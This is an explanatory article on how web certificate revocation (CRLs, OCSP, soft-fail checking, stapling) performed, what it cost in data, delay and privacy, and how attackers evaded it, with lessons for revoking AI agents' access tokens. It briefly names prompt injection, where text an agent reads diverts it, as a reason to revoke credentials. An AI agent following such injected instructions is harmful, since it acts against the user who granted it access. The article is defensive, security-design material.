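# Certificate revocation failures on the web and what they teach about revoking agent credentials

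## What does it mean to revoke a certificate or an agent's credential?

Revoking a digital certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. A certificate is a small signed file that a website uses to show a browser that it is the genuine site at its address, and every "https" address depends on one. An owner needs to revoke a certificate when something goes wrong before it expires, most urgently when someone steals its secret key. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling outside services, hold comparable credentials. These are the tokens, keys and certificates that let an agent access a mailbox or file store on a user's behalf, and they need revoking when they leak or when users change their minds about the access they granted.

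Web certificates and agent credentials are hard to revoke for the same reason. An issuer (on the web, a certificate authority, or CA) signs a statement about a holder, which may be a website or an agent. The relying party, which decides whether to accept the credential, checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The check is only a calculation, so it gives the same result even after the credential is stolen. Everyone who might still accept the credential therefore has to learn of its withdrawal some other way, and the issuer often does not know who they are.

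*RFC 5280*, the internet standard for certificates, describes a benefit of the same property (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008). Because a browser can verify the signature and dates by itself, certificates can pass through untrusted servers and sit in unsecured storage without harm.

### What a certificate binds together

Geoff Huston, who writes about internet infrastructure for the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, obtained a certificate in April 2026 just to revoke it, and printed it in full in APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026). The certificate contains a name (revoked.potaroo.net, along with any name directly beneath it), a public key, a serial number and the issuer's name. Its notBefore and notAfter dates make it valid from 21 April to 20 July 2026. It also gives the web address where the issuer, the high-volume CA Let's Encrypt, publishes its revocations. The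 issuer's signature covers all of this, so changing any entry makes the signature invalid.

The public key has a matching private key, which should never leave the owner's server. Anyone can download the certificate, so at the start of a connection the browser requires the server to prove that it has the private key. Theft of this key is so damaging because, as the security researcher Scott Helme explains, whoever copies it can prove to any browser that they are the site.

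A Let's Encrypt key named E8 signed Huston's certificate, and a browser need not know that key in advance. Browsers start from a limited set of root keys and have to build a chain from one of them to the website. According to Cooper and colleagues, the root must have issued the first certificate in the chain, the holder of each certificate must be the issuer of the next, the last must be the website's own, and all must be valid at the time of the check. An issuer can therefore revoke a certificate in the middle of the chain and invalidate every certificate that depends on it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that bind public CAs, allow seven days to revoke such an intermediate certificate and 24 hours to revoke a website's certificate if its key has been stolen.

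### Why issuers revoke

The most obvious reason to revoke a certificate is a compromised key, and the CA must do so within 24 hours of having evidence of the compromise. It has the same deadline when the holder asks for revocation in writing, or when the CA finds that it cannot rely on its own check of who controls the domain. The CA has up to five days if it discovers that it issued the certificate in breach of the rules, that details in the certificate are wrong, that someone misused it, or that the holder has lost the legal right to the domain name. Many revocations involve no attacker. *CA/Revocation Reasons*, guidance for CAs from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also covers cases where a site shuts down, a company changes its name, or a new certificate replaces an old one.

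However, an attacker can abuse revocation to take someone else's site offline. In Mozilla's example, Alice leaves her certificate request, which contains her public key, in a public code repository. Eve copies it and obtains a certificate for her own domain that contains Alice's key. She then reports the key as compromised. If the CA responds by revoking every certificate with that key, Alice's site goes offline. Mozilla therefore forbids CAs from revoking other holders' certificates on such a report unless the reporter proves possession of the private key or the CA has other verifiable evidence of a compromise.

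Revocation on the web is also final, and the only permitted remedy is a new certificate with a new serial number. Huston notes that an issuer could in theory make a revoked certificate valid again by deleting its entry from the issuer's list of revocations, since the certificate itself never changed.

### Checking against a list

A certificate revocation list, or CRL, is a signed, dated list of the serial numbers an issuer has revoked. To check Huston's certificate against one, a browser would take five steps:

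1. Read the address of the list from the certificate.
2. Download the list.
3. Verify the signature on the list and build a chain from the signing key to a trusted root.
4. Compare the current time with the list's two dates: thisUpdate, when the issuer released it, and nextUpdate, the date by which a newer one will be out.
5. Search the list for the certificate's serial number.

A match means refusal. The absence of a match means only that the issuer had not revoked the certificate when it signed the list.

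The list that Huston downloaded from Let's Encrypt was issued on 22 April 2026 (thisUpdate), with the next due by 1 May (nextUpdate). It holds 1,562 serial numbers. The two entries he shows are dated 21 January, 91 days before the list was issued. Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days, so both had expired. This fits a rule in RFC 5280 that an entry must stay until it has appeared on one scheduled list after the certificate expires. Longer certificate lifetimes therefore lead to longer lists.

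The nine days matter because a browser may store the list and reuse it. Any copy with a good signature counts as valid until its nextUpdate, so a browser that fetched this one on 22 April had no need to fetch another before May. Let's Encrypt published new lists more often than that. Huston also shows a copy dated 27 hours later, which includes his own certificate, revoked on 21 April. The CA/Browser Forum requires a new list within 24 hours of each revocation. A browser may therefore use an old copy for up to nine days, and the actual delay depends on when it last downloaded the list. Cooper and colleagues ask only for a "suitably recent" list and let local policy define the term.

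The exposure window is the time between a decision to revoke a credential and the last moment a relying party still accepts it. A CA may take 24 hours to act on evidence of a stolen key. If one of these lists is signed just before the CA acts, it won't include the revoked certificate, and it stays usable for nine days. In the worst case, even a browser that always checks the list could therefore accept the certificate until ten days after the evidence arrived. The exposure window is the last nine of those days.

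### Asking about one certificate

Downloading 1,562 serial numbers to look up one is wasteful. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines the alternative, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask the issuer about a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the issuer's name and key. A server that the issuer runs or authorises, called the responder, returns a signed answer: good, revoked or unknown. At a minimum, "good" means only that no current certificate with that serial number is revoked. The protocol does not guarantee that anyone ever issued such a certificate, though the CA/Browser Forum's rules largely close that gap for public CAs.

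The browser must confirm six things before it accepts an answer about a certificate's status. The answer must concern the right certificate and have a valid signature. The signer must be the responder the browser meant to ask, and must be currently authorized to answer for that certificate. The thisUpdate time must be recent enough, and the nextUpdate time, if there is one, must be in the future. Error messages such as "try later" are not signed. Santesson and colleagues specify that the browser should not accept the certificate until an answer arrives, but browsers mostly did not follow this rule, and in practice neither revocation lists nor status queries protected users reliably.

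An OCSP answer often predates the browser's query, because responders may sign answers in advance and send the same one repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues had expected in 2008 that the answer to every online query would reflect a revocation once the issuer had accepted the report of it. Huston gives an example of an answer from March 2022, when Let's Encrypt still ran responders. It lists the certificate's status as "revoked", with a thisUpdate of 13 March and a nextUpdate of 20 March. If a browser had stored a "good" answer with those dates, it could have trusted the certificate for the whole week, even if the certificate was revoked in the meantime. The CA/Browser Forum accepts validity periods for OCSP answers from eight hours to ten days.

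*RFC 9919* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues), a version of the protocol for very large systems, requires browsers and other clients to store answers and reuse them. Clients must reject an answer that has no nextUpdate time, or whose nextUpdate time has passed, with a small allowance for clocks that disagree. A client can try to force a fresh answer by putting a random number, called a nonce, in its query for the responder to sign. But an answer tied to one query can't be reused for another, so *RFC 9919* advises clients to leave out the nonce and judge freshness by the answer's timestamps.

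### What an agent carries

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to gather a year's receipts. The assistant reads the user's mail through one outside service and their files through another. Both services are relying parties, and each has its own issuer that grants the assistant access. The credentials for this access can take several forms, and one assistant may well hold more than one kind.

| Credential | How it works | What a thief needs |
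|---|---|---|
| API key | A fixed secret string that a service gives to an account or program, which sends it with each request | A copy of the string |
| Bearer token | A credential, usually with an expiry date and limited permissions, that works for anyone who has a copy of it | A copy of the token |
| Key-bound token | A token that the service accepts only from a caller who also proves control of a particular private key | The token and the use of the private key |
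| Refresh token | A longer-lived token that the assistant shows only to the issuer, in exchange for a new short-lived token | A copy, plus the assistant's own login or key where the issuer asks for one |
| Client certificate | A certificate like a website's, which the calling program presents to the service | The private key |

An API key is in effect the crudest kind of bearer credential. A service that receives one cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources that rates the revocation of API keys as manual and irregular. Better schemes are usually based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Under OAuth, the mail service might give the assistant a token that only permits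 reading mail, along with a refresh token. According to the review, how easily such tokens can be revoked depends on the deployment.

Binding a token to a key stops a thief who has only a copy of the token, but it does not show that the model chose an action for the purpose the user approved. A credential may therefore need revoking even when its rightful holder still has it. Surapani and colleagues list a broader set of triggers than the web's, including leaked credentials, the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, unusual patterns of calls, and signs of prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that divert it. The end of a task is a trigger even when nothing has gone wrong, so the assistant's access should end once the receipts are in. The review also provides for a suspended state, separate from retirement. The CA/Browser Forum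 does not allow suspension for website certificates.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on users' authority to act through agents, proposes that a user should be able to end an assistant's access to a mailbox and keep the mailbox, and that revocation should also stop automated actions that are still pending. A service could cancel a token promptly and still not meet this standard.

### Three basic designs

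Relying parties can learn of a withdrawal by asking the issuer when someone presents the credential. OCSP does this for certificates, and introspection does it for tokens. With introspection, the mail service asks the issuer whether the assistant's token is still active. Relying parties can also keep a list and look the credential up locally, as they do with a CRL. The equivalent for agents is a status list, a published array with one or a few bits for each credential.

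In the remaining design, the holder provides fresh proof that its credential is still valid. With stapling, a website fetches the OCSP answer for its own certificate and sends the two together. The CA signs and dates the answer, so the browser can rely on it without trusting the website. Short-lived credentials need no separate proof. Adam Langley of Google argued for them in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), saying that if certificates lasted only a few days, a CA could revoke one by declining to renew it.

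These designs differ in who must contact whom, and when. To ask about a credential's status, the relying party must contact the issuer at each use, unless a stored answer will do. With a list, it makes contact only occasionally, but most of the entries are for credentials it will never see. With fresh proof, the holder must contact the issuer instead, before the old proof expires. Huston's argument favours fresh proof. A CRL or an OCSP response describes a certificate's status at some moment in the past, as does the certificate itself, so he asks why a certificate with a short enough life should need either.

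*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. It describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when a service validates a token entirely offline. It considers a status service that relying parties can query, and tokens that last about five minutes, which the agent must keep refreshing, adding some delay. If the receipts assistant held five-minute tokens for both services and its user withdrew consent at noon, its access should end by about 12:05, provided that both issuers knew of the withdrawal at noon and refused the next refresh.

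## What did revocation checks cost in data, delay and privacy?

For years a browser could check whether a certificate had been revoked only by downloading its issuer's list or by sending the issuer a query. Lists used too much data. Queries were small, but they made users wait and revealed to the issuer which sites they were opening. Users bore most of this burden, and issuers paid for the servers and bandwidth.

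### Downloading whole lists

Mozilla's *CRLite*, which introduces Firefox's current way of checking for revoked certificates, counted about 3,000 active CRLs in 2025, with a total size of 300 MB. The average list was therefore about 100 kB, and a browser checking one certificate needed almost none of it.

A browser could fetch each revocation list when it met a certificate that pointed to it, but the user would then wait for the download before the page loaded. Or it could keep a copy of every list, but the copies would soon go out of date. CAs add tens of thousands of certificates to the lists every day and remove about as many that have expired (Schanck, 2025, *Clubcards for the WebPKI*). A user who downloaded the full set daily would use about 9 GB a month. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) had already found that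 obtaining revocation data often took browsers a lot of time and bandwidth.

Issuers could also publish "delta" lists, which contain only the changes since an earlier full list. These needed support from both CAs and browsers and never came into wide use.

An OCSP query takes far less data than the average CRL. Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, in *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation* (2016), found a median request of 300 bytes and a median response of 1,900 bytes on one university's network on a day in August 2015. At those sizes, the average CRL of 2025 takes as much data as about 45 queries. A CRL takes less data than OCSP only if it is very short or the browser can reuse it for many sites. In tests reported in *Hybrid Online Certificate Status Protocol with Certificate Revocation List for Smart Grid* (2024), one OCSP query used about as much data as a CRL with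 24 entries.

Issuers had to pay to send this data. Schanck cites an estimate by the network company Cloudflare that one CA's monthly bandwidth bill rose by $400,000 after the Heartbleed bug led to mass revocations in 2014. Most browsers didn't download CRLs when they connected to a site. In his article for APNIC, Huston says this was because nobody was willing to wait for them.

### Waiting for an answer

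A secure connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser and the server agree on encryption keys and the server presents its certificate. If the browser has no stored revocation status for that certificate, it must find the address of the issuer's responder, connect to it, send a query and wait for the reply. A browser that checks thoroughly also does this for the intermediate certificates in the chain.

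Stark, Huang and colleagues timed these lookups in 2011 on 242 computers whose users had installed a browser extension. *The Case for Prefetching and Prevalidating TLS Server Certificates* (2012) reports a median of 291 milliseconds (ms) and a mean of 498 ms. How long visitors waited depended heavily on which issuer the website had chosen. The median was 101 ms for GoDaddy's responder and 564 ms for Thawte's, and the slowest replies took over 12 seconds.

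OCSP lookups were much faster by 2015. Zhu and colleagues monitored the internet link of the University of California, Berkeley, for 56 days and recorded about 42 million OCSP requests. The median lookup took just under 20 ms. They attributed this speed to content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of data on servers close to users and by then handled 94% of the queries. Among the queries they could match to a connection, the lookup typically took a tenth as long as the whole connection setup. They concluded that OCSP was viable, and that a browser running the query alongside the handshake would almost never have to wait for it.

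Mozilla more recently found that a query in Firefox delayed the handshake by a median of 100 ms, five times the Berkeley figure. Much of the gap probably comes from where and how the two groups measured. Berkeley has a fast connection with CDN servers nearby, and Zhu and colleagues warn that users with slower connections may wait longer. They also started timing when the browser opened its connection to the responder, so their figure excludes the time taken to find the responder's address.

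As Firefox moved 80% of its checks to data stored on the user's computer, the median handshake fell from 56.4 to 39.9 ms. Most handshakes had never involved a live query, so a drop of 16.5 ms is plausible even if each query took 100 ms. Before the change, according to Schanck, Firefox used an answer stapled by the website for 28% of its checks, a stored answer for 55%, and a live query for the other 17%.

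In a separate experiment with Firefox 130, local checks cut the mean handshake time from 172.4 to 143.4 ms. Schanck attributes this mainly to Firefox sending fewer live queries, which fell from 17% to 2% of checks. If the avoided queries account for the whole 29 ms, each had added nearly 200 ms on average. This rough estimate fits the earlier studies, in which most replies were quick and a few were very slow.

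The delay was therefore modest on average and affected a minority of connections, mostly to sites for which the browser had no recent answer. Users gained little from waiting. At Berkeley, only 0.3% of queries returned "revoked", so nearly all the waiting was for confirmation that a certificate was fine.

### What a query gave away

An OCSP query identifies a certificate by its serial number, not by the website's name, but the issuer knows which site it gave each serial number to. The issuer also sees the query's time and IP address, so it learns that someone at that address was opening a particular site, though not which pages they read. If the certificate covers several sites, the issuer learns only that the user was visiting one of them.

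Browsers usually send these queries over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can read them too. In the Berkeley study, Zhu and colleagues matched 52% of the queries to particular secure connections using the user's IP address, the responder's address, the issuer and the serial number.

Observers on the network path could often learn which site a user was visiting without the OCSP query, because browsers traditionally sent the site's name unencrypted when they looked up its address and again during the handshake. Mozilla has been working to encrypt both, which makes OCSP a more conspicuous gap. The query revealed more to the issuing CA, which plays no other part in a visit to a website and would not otherwise have known about it.

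Zhu and colleagues considered the privacy loss small because browsers store the answers. They counted about one query for every 40 secure connections, and 95% of answers were valid for at least a day. They acknowledge that the ratio is low partly because some software sent no queries at all. Storing answers also hides only repeat visits. If a user opens a medical or political site every day, the issuer may get just one query a week, but that query is enough to reveal the user's interest.

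The stored answers to revocation checks could also expose users. In 2012 Stark and colleagues found that Windows and Mac OS X kept these answers after a private browsing session ended, in every major browser except Firefox. Anyone who later took control of the computer could match the certificate serial numbers in them to websites.

### What issuers are known to have logged

Let's Encrypt gave privacy as its main reason for ending OCSP, although it kept no records of who had asked about which site. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) argues that the law could compel a CA to collect such records. When the service closed in August 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) added that a CA could also retain them by accident.

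Few other CAs had made their practice clear. In *OCSP Requests and Do Not Track*, Hoffman-Andrews (2017) forwarded to CAs a request from Alan Toner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Toner sought CAs that delete logs containing unique identifiers within ten days, with exceptions for cases such as suspected fraud, and could name only Let's Encrypt. Other CAs may also have deleted such logs within that time.

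At least one CA is known to have logged revocation checks. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued a false certificate for google.com, which someone then used against people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT examined the logs of DigiNotar's responder. According to its report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), requests for this certificate's status came from about 300,000 IP addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. Fox-IT planned to give the list to Google so that it could warn users that someone might have read their email. The same logs could also have helped someone find those users.

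Apple also logged IP addresses during checks on the certificates that developers use to sign Mac apps. In November 2020, MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* quoted Apple as saying it had "stopped logging IP addresses" for these checks and would remove any it had collected. Apple said it had never combined data from the checks with information about users or their devices.

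Huston finds it hard to imagine that CAs would not exploit data as valuable as OCSP queries, but he gives no example of one that did. The privacy case against OCSP is therefore mostly about what issuers and observers could do with the queries. That seems reason enough to avoid the leak, since users could not check what happened to their queries.

### The load on issuers

The size of a CRL depends on how many certificates an issuer has revoked, while the number of OCSP queries depends on how much people browse, so a popular website can generate enormous numbers of queries even if no certificates have been revoked. *Certificate Revocation Paradigms*, written when OCSP was still a draft, pointed out that CRLs were meant to reduce the number of requests reaching the CA and that OCSP brought those requests back.

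At its peak in early 2025, Let's Encrypt's service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas puts the rate at more than 140,000 a second. Akamai, a CDN company that had donated its services for ten years, answered most requests from stored copies, and about 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. Helme, who obtained similar figures from Aas in late 2024, notes that these requests required database activity, a sizeable cost for a non-profit that depends on sponsorship and donations.

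An issuer can safely let a CDN deliver its signed revocation answers, because the CDN can't alter an answer without invalidating the signature. In the 2011 measurements, responders had prepared 95.3% of their answers in advance.

When an answer remains valid for longer, browsers send fewer queries but may go on accepting a revoked certificate for longer. In 2015, 57% of the certificates at Berkeley had answers valid for seven to ten days, and only 2% had answers valid for less than a day.

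### The price of fresher answers

Suppose someone opens the same website ten times a day, with more than an hour between visits. The table shows what happens if the issuer shortens how long its answers stay valid. It assumes that the browser always receives a newly signed answer and that each query takes 100 ms, the median in Firefox.

| Answer valid for | Longest time the browser may miss a revocation | Queries per week | Waiting time per week |
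|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 day | 1 day | 7 | 0.7 seconds |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 70 | 7 seconds |

If each answer were valid for one hour, the issuer would receive 70 times as many queries from this user and would learn the time of every visit. It would also have to sign at least 168 answers a week for the certificate instead of one.

Macs stored the results of checks on app developers' certificates for only five minutes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). So almost every time a user opened a signed app, the Mac sent an unencrypted query that an eavesdropper could use to identify the app.

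Stark and colleagues proposed to remove the wait by checking certificates in advance, for example while the user is still typing an address or reading a page of links. The browser could then check more often without making the user wait. But it would send queries about sites that the user never opened, which would add to the issuer's load and give the issuer a misleading record of the user's interests.

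Keeping locally stored lists fresher also burdens the user, but only by using more bandwidth. For Firefox's compressed record of revocations, Schanck estimates that each user downloads 493 kB a day with updates every six hours. The estimate falls to 150 kB with updates every two days and less frequent replacement of the full record. The browser looks up each certificate on the user's computer, so more frequent updates don't reveal anything to the issuer about the sites the user visits.

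## Why did soft-fail checking not stop attackers?

A browser that asks for a certificate's status may get no answer because the responder is down or something on the network blocks the query. A soft-fail browser then accepts the certificate, while a hard-fail browser refuses it. Most browsers soft-failed, so an attacker with a revoked certificate often only had to block the answer. Browser makers knew this but chose soft-fail for practical reasons.

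### Why browsers chose soft-fail

Firefox had a setting that made it refuse any certificate without a good OCSP answer, but Mozilla left it off by default. According to replies in the Mozilla mailing list thread *Why is security.OCSP.require option set to false by default?* (October 2009), some OCSP responders could handle only one or two requests a second. GlobalSign could not keep up with the queries for Mozilla's own add-ons site, and the site went down. Other CAs put a responder's address in their certificates without running a working responder. When Mozilla tested the strict setting, too many sites became unreachable, and users blamed Firefox because the same sites worked in Internet Explorer.

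Some CAs did better. Rob Stradling of Comodo wrote that its responders handled many hundreds of requests a second, and that VeriSign reported over a billion a day. The discussion also covered ipsCA, a CA from which hackers had obtained bogus certificates. ipsCA had revoked nine of them by early August, but in October its responder was out of service, and one of the hackers had given out the private key to a bogus certificate. Firefox did not download CRLs, so it could not learn of the revocation, even with no attacker blocking its queries.

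Wi-Fi login pages were another obstacle to hard-fail checking. A hotel's login page often uses HTTPS, but the network blocks all other traffic, including OCSP queries, until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser would refuse the login page because it could not check the page's certificate, so the guest could not get online.

In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, gave another reason not to hard-fail. If every browser hard-failed, anyone who took down one responder would also take down the many sites that depended on it. Attackers would start flooding responders with traffic, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford to defend them.

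### What hard-fail would cost in availability

Suppose every connection to a website depends on a responder that is up 99.9% of the time, and browsers don't cache its answers. The responder is down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the website is also up 99.9% of the time and the two fail independently, visitors can connect 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. The site is unreachable for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as it would be without this dependence, and its owner can't prevent the responder's outages.

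Many pages load material from several sites. If a page needs ten sites with certificates from ten different issuers, all ten responders are up at once only 0.999¹⁰ = 99.0% of the time, so some part of the page is missing for about 87 hours a year.

All the sites using one issuer's certificates would also fail at the same time. In a 2011 post on ImperialViolet, Langley imagined VeriSign taking six hours to rebuild a corrupted database. He thought the resulting outage would make site owners reconsider using HTTPS at all.

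Stored answers would make an outage less disruptive. If browsers keep answers for seven days and expiry times are evenly spread, only about 5% would expire during an outage of 8.76 hours. First-time visitors have no stored answer, but a CDN may still have a copy. GlobalSign described this effect in a 2020 incident report to Mozilla. Queries about recently checked certificates still got proper answers, while others could fail.

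Some real outages lasted much longer than the example allows. In January 2018, Google's OCSP responder was down for about two days, more than 99.9% uptime would allow in five years. agwa.name's *Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (2018) predicted little practical effect, because Chrome did not use OCSP and other major browsers soft-failed. But one person who appears to have set their browser to hard-fail could not open any Google site over HTTPS.

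Let's Encrypt's responder was unavailable in May 2017 after a change in how its software handled slashes in web addresses (Böck, 2017, *Let's Encrypt downtime*). For 106 minutes the next year, a faulty update made it wrongly reject 90% of the queries that reached its own servers. Most answers already stored by its CDN were unaffected (Let's Encrypt, 2018, *2018.08.23 OCSP Responder Incident*).

Soft-fail lets users reach a site when the revocation responder doesn't answer, but it doesn't help when the answer is wrong. In October 2016, GlobalSign's responder gave faulty answers that led some browsers to treat several GlobalSign intermediate certificates as revoked. The affected sites included The Guardian, Dropbox and the Financial Times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Certificate Snafu Forces Global Sites Offline*. The network company Fastly warned that the problem could last up to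 four days on computers that had stored a wrong answer, though it saw no notable drop in its customers' traffic.

### How each attacker gets past the check

To use a revoked certificate, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic to the site, because otherwise the victim reaches the real site. Langley's argument therefore depends on what else an attacker in that position can do.

An attacker near the user might run a fake Wi-Fi access point or work at an internet provider. Either way, all the victim's traffic passes through the attacker, who can block the OCSP query. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

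Attackers can also send a false answer. *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*, a report bsterne posted to Mozilla's bug tracker in 2009, describes such an attack by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike. His tool intercepted each query and replied with the unsigned code for "try later", a single character "3", and Firefox accepted the certificate. One developer later pointed out that an attacker able to do this could just as well drop the answer. The developer thought the real problem was the checking model, writing that "it only works if we are strict by default", which Mozilla had too many reasons not to be.

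A state attacker may be far from the victim but can control the cables into and out of the country, so it can block the revocation query just as someone on the local Wi-Fi can. Langley's example is Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook.

**An attacker near the website**, or one who hijacks its domain name, has a harder task. A hijacker might persuade the company that registers the name to point it at the attacker's server, but visitors' OCSP queries still reach the issuer. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work in this case, because users would get a firm "revoked" response. By 2014 he had described two ways around it.

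One way for an attacker to get past the check is to replay an old answer. Suppose an attacker steals a site's key on Monday and downloads a "good" answer that is valid for seven days. The CA revokes the certificate on Tuesday. The attacker can still staple Monday's answer to the certificate until the following Monday, and browsers that accept stapled answers will trust it because its signature and dates are valid. Langley notes that site owners usually notice and correct a domain hijacking before such an answer expires.

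The attacker's other option is to get a new certificate. A CA checks that an applicant controls a domain by, for example, looking for a certain page on the site or sending an email. An attacker who controls the site's traffic can pass such a test. If the real owner finds the new certificate and has it revoked, the attacker can get another from a different CA. The attacker can also replay a "good" answer for each certificate in turn. Langley thought this could continue for weeks.

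Hard-fail would have stopped only some of these attacks:

| Attacker's method | Soft-fail browser | Hard-fail browser |
|---|---|---|
| Block the query or return an error | Accepts the revoked certificate | Refuses it |
| Staple an old "good" answer | Accepts the revoked certificate until the answer expires | The same |
| Obtain a new certificate | Accepts the new certificate until it learns of a revocation | The same |

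Langley had tested the simplest method in 2011, using a small proxy that let HTTPS connections through but returned an error for everything else, including revocation checks. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 on Windows only removed the marking for an extended validation (EV) certificate, for which the CA checks the owner's identity more thoroughly. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

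*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The post said Chrome planned to drop online checks and instead receive a list of selected revocations with its updates. By 2014, Chrome had stopped making online checks by default in most cases.

Steve Gibson, a software developer, defended soft-fail in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, published on the site of his company, GRC. He argued that not every attacker can block a revocation check, and that soft-fail is enough to stop those who can't. He also suggested that a user might download a CRL at home and so be protected later on a hostile network. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP, so they would rarely have the CRL. The main exception was a Windows library that downloaded an issuer's CRL once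 it had stored 50 or more OCSP responses from that issuer. Even then, the downloaded CRL probably wouldn't cover the stolen certificate, because CAs split their lists into parts.

Gibson was right that soft-fail can catch some attackers. Someone who hijacks a site's traffic would fail the check if they had no unexpired "good" answer and could not get a new certificate. Attackers may also neglect to block queries. In the DigiNotar attack, queries about the false Google certificate reached the CA's responder, so the attacker had not blocked them. A soft-fail check could have stopped that attack once DigiNotar revoked the certificate, but only until the attacker began blocking queries. Langley's word for soft-fail, "useless", is therefore slightly too strong, but soft-fail is still poor protection because a prepared attacker can defeat it so easily.

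### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues studied both the certificates on the web and the browsers that were supposed to check them. Their certificate data came from 74 scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses, made between October 2013 and March 2015. The scans found 38.5 million different certificates, of which about 5.1 million were website certificates that browsers would have trusted at some point. A chart in their slides shows that CAs had revoked over 8% of the unexpired ones, compared with about 1% before the Heartbleed bug.

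For the browsers, they built 244 test configurations and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The tests varied the number of intermediate certificates from none to three, and used CRLs, OCSP or both. Some used EV certificates. In some tests one certificate in the chain was revoked, and in others its status was unavailable. The researchers produced this second situation in four ways:

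- The revocation server's domain name did not exist.
- The server returned a "not found" error.
- The server did not respond.
- The OCSP responder answered "unknown".

Each configuration had its own domain name and web server. A test page tried to load a file from each server, and a failed load showed that the browser had refused the certificate.

No mobile browser in the tests checked for revocation. On Android, the built-in browser and Chrome both requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when the answer was "revoked". The researchers could not test Firefox for Android, which did check, according to Gibson.

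On desktop computers, nearly all browsers accepted a website's certificate when its status was unavailable. Internet Explorer 11 refused it, and Internet Explorer 10 asked the user what to do. But Safari, Opera 31 and every tested version of Internet Explorer refused the chain if they could not get the CRL for the first intermediate certificate. Firefox 40 did not check CRLs and accepted the certificate whenever OCSP failed. Chrome 44 mostly limited its online checks to EV certificates.

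These results describe browsers from 2015, and the researchers could not always tell why a browser behaved as it did. They thought a missing check on a desktop browser might be a bug or a deliberate choice, but they believed that makers of phone browsers left out the checks to save users' bandwidth.

### The case for hard-fail

Liu and colleagues favoured hard-fail. They argued that a browser cannot be sure a certificate is still good if it cannot get the certificate's status, and that refusing the certificate would make users more aware of the risk. Customers who lost access might also press CAs to run more reliable responders.

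Browser makers had argued that hard-fail would turn CRL servers and OCSP responders into single points of failure and attractive targets for attackers. Liu and colleagues countered that browsers can cache CRLs and OCSP responses, and that CAs can distribute them through CDNs like other static content. This would make outages rarer and less harmful, but a hotel network that blocks the responder would also block the CDN's copies.

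Browser makers also did not want to move first. In the 2009 discussion, Stradling suggested that browsers force CAs to take OCSP seriously by requiring it. A Mozilla developer replied that Firefox could not do this alone, because users would think Firefox was broken. The developer instead proposed a red warning bar, which would let users open the site but give its owner a reason to complain to the CA. Johnathan Nightingale of Mozilla questioned whether the warning would help users make better decisions. The developer also hoped that Firefox could block connections without a good answer once every CA had to support OCSP, but Firefox was still soft-failing in the 2015 tests.

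By then hard-fail was probably less disruptive than it had been in 2009. Gibson had used Firefox's strict setting since Mozilla first offered it and reported no problems, and Internet Explorer 11 refused website certificates of unknown status by default. But one user's experience is weak evidence about rare failures, which could be large. During Google's outage in 2018, a strict browser without a stored answer could have lost access to all of Google's sites for two days. Hard-fail would have protected users from attackers who block queries, but not from those who replay old answers or obtain new certificates.

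### Signed software

Langley made an exception for code signing, in which a developer signs a program so that the user's computer can check who made it. Someone who steals a developer's signing key can put a valid signature on malware and email it to thousands of people without controlling any of their networks. But once the issuer revokes the certificate, each computer that checks online will reject the program unless the attacker can also block its query. A soft-fail check therefore makes the attack much harder, even though the check works the same way as in a browser.

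Apple relies on such checks for Mac apps from outside its App Store. Before OCSP, Macs seem to have used a local database of revoked certificates that was updated every couple of weeks at best, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020). With OCSP, Apple could block an app within minutes of revoking its developer's certificate. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS has checked app signatures online for over 2 years* (2020) gives Shlayer and MacOffers as examples of signed malware that make such checks necessary. Quick revocation also means that mistakes take effect quickly, as when an accidental revocation stopped some old HP printer software from working.

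### The Mac outage of November 2020

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released its Big Sur operating system, many Mac users found that their apps would not open. The developer Jeff Johnson traced the problem to trustd, the background program that checks certificates, which was trying to reach Apple's responder. He found that blocking this connection let the apps open again, as recorded in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of user posts. AppleInsider reported that disconnecting the Mac from the internet also worked.

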